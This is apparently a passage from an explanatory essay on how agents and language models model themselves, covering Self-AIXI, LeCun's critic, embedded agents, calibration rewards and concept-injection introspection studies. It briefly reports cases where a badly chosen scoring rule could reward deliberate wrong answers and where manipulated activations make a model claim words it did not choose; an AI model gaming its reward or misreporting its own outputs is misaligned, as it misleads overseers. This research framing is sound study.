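| Progress on the lamp since the last try | – | 0 | 0 |
| Progress on the lever since the last try | – | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will keep watching a lamp that flickers at random, because its error there stays high. If it is rewarded for learning progress instead, it will work a lever until it can no longer improve its predictions of what the lever does, then explore something else.

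Learning progress is a better measure of the learner than error is, because it compares errors on the same data and only the weights differ. If a program instead compares today's error with yesterday's error on other data, the error may have fallen because the world became easier to predict. In latent prediction, the targets change along with the encoder, so a fair comparison would have to use one fixed set of targets. Even when progress is measured cleanly, it gives the agent only one number about its recent past. To act on it, the agent has to predict where progress will be high, and that prediction can go out of date.

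### What a value function knows about the policy

The self-model in Haber's agent has to look several steps ahead, and the later losses depend on actions the agent hasn't chosen yet. Haber and colleagues note that it therefore has to average over the agent's own policy. Reinforcement learning has a standard tool of the same form. A value function estimates the reward an agent will collect from a given situation onward if it keeps following its policy:

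$$V^\pi_\nu(h) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid h\bigr],$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $\pi$ the policy, $\nu$ the environment, and $\gamma$ a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is the world model's loss, Haber's $\sigma(a)$ is a short-range, undiscounted version of this with the next action as an extra input.

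Any change to the agent's habits can change its values, so a value function has to absorb some information about the policy. Separating that information from the environment's contribution is harder. Return to the two-state system, in which the agent switches between A and B with probability $q$ and the environment independently flips the state with probability $r$. Let the agent earn a point for every step in A. Then

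$$V(A) - V(B) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-2q)(1-2r)},$$

and the two values always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, very different agents have the same values:

| Agent switches | Environment flips | $V(A)$ | $V(B)$ | In A, value of staying minus value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | Never | 6.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Never | 10% of the time | 6.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 90% of the time | Always | 6.8 | 3.2 | −3.2 |

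The last column shows that action-values, which estimate the reward that follows a particular action, do distinguish the cases. A state's value is the average of its action-values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, so $q$ can be calculated from all three numbers for state A. With three or more actions, one such equation per state isn't enough to determine how often the agent takes each one.

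When someone installs a new policy, the value function's estimates stay the same until the agent has collected new rewards and learned from them.

A value function doesn't have to describe the agent that uses it. Destrade and colleagues trained JEPA encoders so that the distance between two embeddings approximates the discounted number of steps from one state to the other, which makes distance to the goal a better guide for planning. Their best version succeeded in 71 and 96 percent of trials in the room with a wall and 63 percent in the maze, outperforming the models with the variance penalty in each case. The training data came from random movement, but the loss is asymmetric, so the distances are meant to reflect the shortest routes the data allow rather than typical ones. They suspect that the data-collecting policy still matters in practice, since neighboring states look far apart if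 that policy wandered between them. The encoder would then have learned about the policy that collected the data instead of the planning agent's.

### The critic in LeCun's architecture

LeCun's plan for an autonomous agent includes both a JEPA and a value function. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the world model, built on a JEPA, predicts the states that would result from a proposed series of actions. The cost module scores those states, and the actor searches for the series of actions with the lowest cost. A short-term memory records states and costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

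The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and computes the agent's immediate discomfort, such as damage to its body or wasted energy. The critic is trainable and predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later. Both the critic and the world model look into the future, but they would go out of date for different reasons:

| Change | World model's predictions | Critic's predictions |
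|---|---|---|
| Engineers double the cost of using energy | Still right | Too low |
| The actor gets better at planning | Still right | Too high |
| Ice forms on the floor | Wrong | Probably wrong |

The first two changes alter the agent but not the world. They don't affect the world model, because it takes actions as input and does not evaluate the results. Any agent with the same body could use it. The critic estimates this agent's future returns, and the agent uses those estimates to choose actions. This makes the critic a better place to look for a self-model than the JEPA, even though the JEPA is the part that trains on the system's own embeddings.

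The critic would still give only one number for each situation, so a high predicted cost could mean that the floor is icy or that the actor is clumsy, the same ambiguity as in the two-state table. Meta AI presented all this as a plan and listed how to train the critic as an open question.

### Self-AIXI's model of its own policy

A direct way to separate the policy from the environment is to learn a model of each. AIXI, the idealized agent, learns only a model of the environment. It starts with a large class of possible environments and a prior probability for each, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes what happens. Averaging the environments, weighted by these probabilities, gives a mixture, $\xi$. AIXI then looks for the best plan by searching through everything it might do and everything that could follow under $\xi$.

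Self-AIXI adds a class of possible policies, again with a prior. It uses its own past actions as data about which policy it is running, and the average of the policies, weighted by their probabilities, is a second mixture, $\zeta$. Suppose the cart program initially assigns equal probability to two policies, one that pushes right 90% of the time and one that pushes right half the time. It then predicts a push to the right with probability 0.70. After three pushes to the right, the probability of the first policy rises to 0.85, and the predicted probability of another push to the right rises to 0.84.

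The agent then chooses

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h, a).$$

For each available action, the agent estimates how much reward would follow if it took that action now and then behaved as $\zeta$ predicts from then on. It takes the action with the highest estimate. This replaces AIXI's search through plans with a single step of optimization. By the agent's own estimate, the chosen action is at least as good as what $\zeta$ would have done on average. The action then becomes part of the history, so $\zeta$ learns to predict the improved behavior, and the next choice improves on that behavior.

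Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that these small improvements eventually bring Self-AIXI's expected reward up to AIXI's. The difference, computed under $\xi$, shrinks to zero in any environment in the class, on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. The proof first shows that $\zeta$ comes to predict the agent's actions so well that one step of optimization hardly improves on it. If no single change of action gains more than $\beta$ on average, then, under a further condition, the whole policy is within about $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal, which is $10\beta$ for a discount of 0.9. When they compared computable approximations of the two agents, Self-AIXI's did better in three environments and equally well in two.

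The agent must also be "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that departing from its usual behavior for one step must not make its average shortfall much worse. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites Wyeth's objection that the proof's assumptions are unjustified, and offers a repair in which Self-AIXI takes a random action a small fraction $\tau$ of the time. With two actions and $\tau = 0.1$, each action has a chance of at least 0.05 at every step, so any particular run of three actions happens at least once in 8,000 tries on average. A mistaken belief about an unusual course of action then can't last forever. However, the agent never stops taking random actions, so it only gets close to optimal.

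Both proofs also require the class of policies to contain the agent's own policy, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because adding the agent's policy to the class changes $\zeta$, which in turn changes the policy. Catt and colleagues left open which interesting classes satisfy it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies reflective oracles to the problem. A reflective oracle is a mathematical device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases.

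Self-AIXI uses an explicit model of its own behavior, $\zeta$, for every decision. It has no privileged access to that behavior, because an observer with the same prior and a record of the same history would compute the same $\zeta$. If someone tampered with how the agent picks actions, $\zeta$ would at first give the old prediction, which would change only as new actions were observed. This update would happen through ordinary inference, whereas a value function would need retraining.

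Kim and Lee also describe AIQI, an agent that uses neither model. It predicts its own returns directly from the history and a proposed action, takes the action with the highest predicted return, and occasionally acts at random. They prove that, given a grain of truth, it too ends up close to optimal in every environment in the class. So an agent can learn to act nearly optimally without separating its own behavior from the environment's. But when AIQI learns from a history that another policy produced, it favors the actions that would yield high returns if that policy took over afterward. Kim and Lee prove that in some environments this keeps it from behaving optimally, even where AIXI would succeed.

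### How this differs from SPR

Catt and colleagues count SPR, PBL and BYOL-Explore as earlier work on "self prediction", but those methods learn a different part of the agent's future. The chance that an agent takes action $a$ and then finds itself with embedding $z'$ has two factors:

$$P(a, z' \mid h) = P(a \mid h)\; P(z' \mid h, a).$$

SPR learns the second factor, and Self-AIXI's $\zeta$ is the first. Self-AIXI also needs a version of the second factor, $\xi$, which predicts observations and rewards instead of embeddings.

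Latent prediction without action inputs learns the sum of this product over all actions, which mixes the two factors. A value function sums over actions in the same way at every future step.

### Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy and its environment in separate mixtures, so learning about one never changes its beliefs about the other, which is a mistake when the environment contains another agent like it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues replace the two mixtures with one. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a probability distribution over whole histories in which the agent's actions are events like any others. The mixture of universes, $\rho$, supplies both a self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, and an environment model, $\rho(e \mid h, a)$, where $e$ is the next observation and reward. The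 agent therefore predicts its own action and then uses that action as evidence about which universe it is in.

The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows what this changes. Two copies of a program each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a program considers two universes equally likely, and both copies cooperate with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other.

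| | Chance that the twin cooperates | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Separate beliefs, cooperate | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Separate beliefs, defect | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| One joint belief, cooperate | 0.82 | 2.46 |
| One joint belief, defect | 0.18 | 1.72 |

A program with separate beliefs gets no evidence about its twin from its own choice, so defecting looks better. Under a joint belief, cooperating looks better because it is evidence for the cooperative universe.

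People have long disagreed about whether this is good reasoning. Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should consider only what its action brings about, and the agent's choice doesn't cause its twin to do anything. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news. They do so partly because it opens routes to cooperation, and partly for the practical reason that the predictive models in today's AI systems estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

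Their main result on behavior again assumes a grain of truth, here that the class of universes contains the real one, including the agent. Embedded agents that interact for long enough then approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. The equilibrium is subjective because an agent can keep mistaken beliefs about actions it never takes. Reaching the stronger equilibrium, in which the beliefs match the real similarities between agents, requires additional conditions.

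Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent has some reason to expect others like itself before it has met any. Their universal prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes 2,000, but describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. This resembles Schmidhuber's account of mirror neurons, in which compression favors one representation for oneself and others. In Meulemans and colleagues' theory, however, the agent can't lose track of which agent it is, because every history marks some actions as its own.

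To supply the grain of truth, they extend reflective oracles to the embedded case and construct a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. They prove that such a predictor exists but don't provide one that a computer can run. They propose embedded agents as an idealized picture of AI agents built on foundation models, which also predict actions and observations in a single sequence. The comparison is suggestive, but the convergence theorems don't automatically apply to these AI agents, because the theorems assume a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses include itself, and nobody has shown that a pretrained transformer is one.

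## What do language models learn about themselves from training?

A language model spends most of its training predicting text that it didn't write. At each position in a document, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the token that follows. As with BERT's masked words, the right answer comes from the text and doesn't depend on the model.

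This stage, called pretraining, can still teach a model things that happen to be true of it. Some documents describe language models and their weaknesses, and the model can repeat those descriptions when a user asks it about itself. The training text also contains many accounts of people examining their own thoughts, and Gemini's story of reading its poem aloud probably imitated these.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. It applies the same loss to example conversations with responses written by people or other models, so the model is still learning to match their behavior.

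LLM-JEPA adds latent prediction to fine-tuning. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes the method as treating a text description and the matching code as two views of the same thing. For example, the model might get the phrase "lines that contain a digit" and a search pattern that finds such lines. It learns to predict the embedding of one from the embedding of the other. The model produces these embeddings itself, but they vary with the text, as BYOL's vary with the image. The survey reports better results than ordinary fine-tuning on several benchmarks, though the method needs data that comes in natural pairs. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, improved on it by storing training pairs in a memory and replaying relevant ones. The memory does not record the model's own past errors or states.

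### Rewards for correct answers and honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own output. It writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. None of this requires the model to report anything about itself. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a lucky guess scores the same as a careful derivation.

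The training program can estimate how often a model solves a particular problem. GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group average. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, six right answers out of eight give an average of 0.75, which estimates the model's success rate on that problem. The program discards this average after using it to calculate how strongly to reinforce each answer.

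Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the model produce a similar number. After reasoning in writing, it gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2 .$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
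|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$, which is highest when $q = p$. For example, an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states a confidence of 0.7, but only 0.40 if it states 1. A model that always states $q = p$ earns $p^2$ on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

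Some scoring rules lack that second property. If the logarithmic loss replaced the Brier score, a model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and honestly stated 50% confidence, would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A model that gave an answer certain to be wrong, and stated zero confidence, would receive 0, so training could favor deliberate mistakes.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that some uncertainty was justified. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

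| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, with a separate classifier giving the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

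In the second row, both calibration errors equal the share of wrong answers, as they would for a model that always claimed complete certainty. Rewarding correctness alone had made the model much better at the task but left its stated confidence almost useless.

The classifier in the third row is a separate network that reads the question and the written solution and estimates whether the answer is right. On HotpotQA, it was nearly as well calibrated as the model trained to judge itself, so an outside reader could apparently get most of the same information from the reasoning. On the other datasets, the self-judging model was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Given a right and a wrong answer picked at random, it assigned higher confidence to the right one 68 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the classifier. The comparison is imperfect because the classifier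 was judging a different model's answers.

Damani and colleagues suggest that one reason for the better generalization may be that the model's confidence has to keep adjusting as the model improves during training. This adjustment happens through retraining, and they didn't test whether the confidence follows a change made afterward. If someone erased a group of facts from the finished model, its written reasoning might become more hesitant and its confidence might fall. Whether this passed the tracking test would depend on whether the reasoning counts as input, which is also the difficulty with reports of sampling temperature.

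### Models that predict their own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asks models to predict properties of their own responses, so the right answer to the same question can differ between models. For example, a model asked to continue "Early in 1931, the" might write "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, the researchers quote the prompt and ask what the second character of the model's response would be. The right answer is "i" for this model but may be another letter for a model that continues the sentence differently. The researchers ask for a property because a model asked for the whole response could just answer the original prompt. They also don't let the model write out any reasoning first.

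Before training, the models did about as well as a baseline that always gives the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, its accuracy on question sets not used in training rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model that had learned to predict its own behavior had done more than memorize examples. They trained a second model to predict the first model's behavior, using the same number and mix of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did after training on examples of Llama's behavior, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. They conclude that models have privileged access to their own behavior.

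Another experiment comes close to the tracking test. The researchers took a model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on another model's responses to change its behavior. This training included no questions about the model's own behavior, yet the model still predicted itself well. The same weights produce the behavior and the predictions, so fine-tuning changed both, but nothing in the fine-tuning corrected the predictions.

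Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, by working out internally what it would answer and then picking out the second character of that answer. A model that did this would not need a stored description of its habits, which could go out of date. It would struggle with responses too long to work out internally, and the models did fail to predict properties of longer outputs such as stories. The training also didn't help them with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

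Llama could learn its own behavior more easily than GPT-4o can simply because the two models have different training data and architectures, and so may represent the same prompt very differently. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controls for similarity between models. It tests 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differ only in their random starting weights.

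One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical feature. For each pair, the researchers measured how much more probable a model finds the first sentence,

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2),$$

and how strongly the same model prefers that sentence when a prompt asks which is better English. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match them better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model.

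Song and colleagues found no such advantage. In their grammar experiment, the more alike two models were, the better one model's stated preferences matched the other's probabilities. A model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on word prediction, gave the same result. The models did well on the grammar questions whether judged by their stated answers or by their probabilities, but the two measures agreed only weakly. Pretraining had taught the models to assign probabilities to sentences and to answer questions about grammar, but the second ability didn't seem to draw on the first.

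These models had no training in self-prediction, so the study doesn't overturn Binder and colleagues' result. But it shows that a convincing version would need a second model that closely resembles the first.

Later studies disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behavior better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Some of that advantage may come from the model's access to its own reasoning text, although the effect also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write such text. The other explainers came from different model families, so the advantage could again be due to similarity. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own responses or each other's. Training helped a lot, but each model learned to predict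 the other as well as the other learned to predict itself, even though the two models aren't similar.

### Training models to explain their activations

MYCIN, a rule-based medical program from the 1970s, had a system for explaining its decisions (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A transformer has no list of rules from which to build an explanation, so in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used measurements of a network as the correct answers when training a model to explain it.

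In the main task, the explainer receives a direction in another network's activation space and has to describe the text that activates it. If the direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". The researchers took the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many parts that are easier to interpret, and used existing descriptions of them as targets.

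The network being explained was Llama-3.1-8B. The table's middle column scores how well the new descriptions match the existing ones, out of 100. The last column tests the explainers on complete activation vectors, which they hadn't trained on. It shows the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the activity predicted from their descriptions and the real activity.

| Explainer | Match with existing descriptions | Predicting activity from descriptions of complete activations |
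|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of the network explained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Reusing the description of the nearest known direction | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues describe this as evidence for privileged access. But the predecessor does about as well as the copy, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations. Performance correlated with activation similarity, and the 70B model did much better when the researchers first trained a projection to translate the smaller model's activations into the larger model's. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in prompted answers.

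The network's advantage was larger on two other tasks. In one, the researchers replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations with those from another prompt, such as one about Rome instead of Paris, and the explainer had to predict the effect on the output. In the other, it had to predict the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question. The trained Qwen3-8B got 64.0 percent of answers exactly right on the first task and 83.4 percent on the second, while Llama-3.1-8B got 54.1 and 58.1 percent. Without training, Qwen3-8B got 5.0 and 8.9 percent. These comparisons didn't include a close relative of Qwen3-8B, so they don't show whether the advantage came from self-knowledge or from the similarity between the explainer and the model it explained.

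Li and colleagues qualify the phrase "their own computations" because the target is a frozen network. Fine-tuning changes the explainer, so it learns to describe the model it was before fine-tuning. If someone altered the frozen network so that the direction for cities began to respond to animals, the explainer would receive the same direction and still describe cities. It would fail the tracking test, much like an SPR predictor whose target encoder has changed.

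A model may be able to predict its own activations without using them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines a design in which Ji-An and colleagues computed labels from a model's activations, showed it labeled sentences, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, but simple classifiers given only the raw word embeddings did at least as well, so the labels largely reflected properties of the sentences. When Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel chose an activation direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

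### Reports on behavior that training changed

Plunkett and colleagues, who ran the study of fine-tuned models reporting how they weighed factors in a choice, avoided this problem by generating the weights at random. Nothing in a question therefore reveals, for instance, how much price counts against size. *Can LLMs Introspect?* considers these strong controls against guessing from the input.

Betley and colleagues found that models could also describe behavior they had not been trained to describe. They fine-tuned one model on examples of insecure code and others on behavior such as taking risks. The model trained on insecure code, for instance, described the code it writes as insecure.

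In both cases the system changed, and its report about itself changed to match. It's less clear that this passes the tracking test, because the reports may come from facts stored during fine-tuning, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge about their own results.

According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), models can sometimes still describe their learned behavior when fine-tuning adds only a single constant vector to their activations. A single vector has little room to store a separate fact about the behavior. Perhaps the same vector pushes the model toward risky choices and toward words like "risky" when it describes itself. The description would then be accurate because it has the same cause as the behavior, without the model inspecting either one. A better test would reverse the behavior by some means other than new examples and see whether the description also reversed.

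### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey changes a model's activations directly, without retraining it, a technique he calls concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", he records the activations when the model reads "Tell me about bread" and subtracts their average over other words. He then tells the model that a researcher may be injecting thoughts into its mind, asks whether it detects one, and adds the vector to the activations at one layer:

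$$h' = h + \alpha v_{\text{bread}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The text is the same with and without the injection, as the tracking test requires.

A trial counts as a success only if the model detects the injection before mentioning the word and then names the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect anything. Opus 4.1 still answered "no" during injection to unrelated questions where that was the obvious answer, so the injection didn't just make it more likely to say yes.

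Success depended heavily on the injection's strength and the prompt. A weak injection often went unnoticed, and a strong one could take over the answer or garble it. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the injections, 2 of 50 answers showed signs of real detection. Opus 4.1 was the newest model he tested, and later ones may perform differently.

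In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" into its activations before the word appeared, it more often said the word was intended. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" only after the word had appeared, didn't have the same effect. The model therefore seems to use information about its earlier internal state when it judges whether an output was its own. This also means that altering that information can make it claim a word it didn't choose.

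Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injected-thought experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9 percent of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7 percent. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent of cases, and Llama in at most 12.9 percent. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

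When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8 percent of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. A model that could partly read the injected concept should make related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably detecting what it is, and then guess. As further evidence, they report that having the model produce the injected word earlier in the conversation raised Qwen's correct naming from 6.1 to 23.8 percent at one layer, and helped naming more than detection at every layer.

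They also asked Qwen some absurd questions under injection. At one setting where detection worked well, it said in 29 percent of answers that it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its detection rate at the same layer, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the whole effect there. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

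Singh and colleagues tested whether the models can distinguish a concept injected into their activations from a strange prompt. They added a condition in which they prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both detected real injections with few false alarms on ordinary prompts, but they also often reported an injection when only the prompt was strange. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

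The injection experiments pass the tracking test for detection alone. It is less clear what the model is detecting, just as a robot without a wheel sensor can't tell a weak motor from ice. A model that reports an injection whenever its activity looks unusual will be right if all the prompts are ordinary, but wrong when it gets a strange one. Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence, because the injected vector also makes the model more likely to say the word.

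### Where the ability comes from

No stage of standard training includes the task of detecting changes to the model's own activations. Lindsey found that models with only pretraining often reported injections that hadn't happened, and that none reported injections more often when one had. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* identifies more precisely when the ability appears, using OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) versions couldn't distinguish trials with injections from trials without them. The ability appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

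To find out what matters about DPO, the researchers trained the SFT version further in several ways. A positive score in the table means the model reported injections more often when they had happened than when they hadn't.

| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
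| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The content of the training pairs seems to matter much less than the comparison between the two examples in each pair. Removing any one subject area did not eliminate the ability, and training on any single area produced it to some degree. The ability was still weak, since after DPO the model detected and correctly named only 7 percent of the injected concepts.

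The researchers traced part of the detection mechanism in Gemma3-27B. Some components in the later layers, which they call gates, push the model toward answering "No". An injection activates many components in earlier layers that together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the main gates to their normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. The gates responded much more weakly to injections in the pretrained model, so later training seems to have built the mechanism and not just made the model more willing to report injections.

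Refusal training appears to suppress the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in activation space that makes Gemma3-27B refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They suggest that such training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Prompts also affect performance. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, though the same approach had helped a Qwen model.

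Training models directly to detect injections works much better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to report injections. The models detected injected concepts they hadn't been trained on up to 95.5 percent of the time, with no false alarms. This ability is easy to explain because the models were trained to report whether someone had changed their activations. DPO doesn't train for this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* shows that DPO's effect comes from the contrast between good and bad responses, but doesn't explain why learning from that contrast makes a model sensitive to changes in its own activations.
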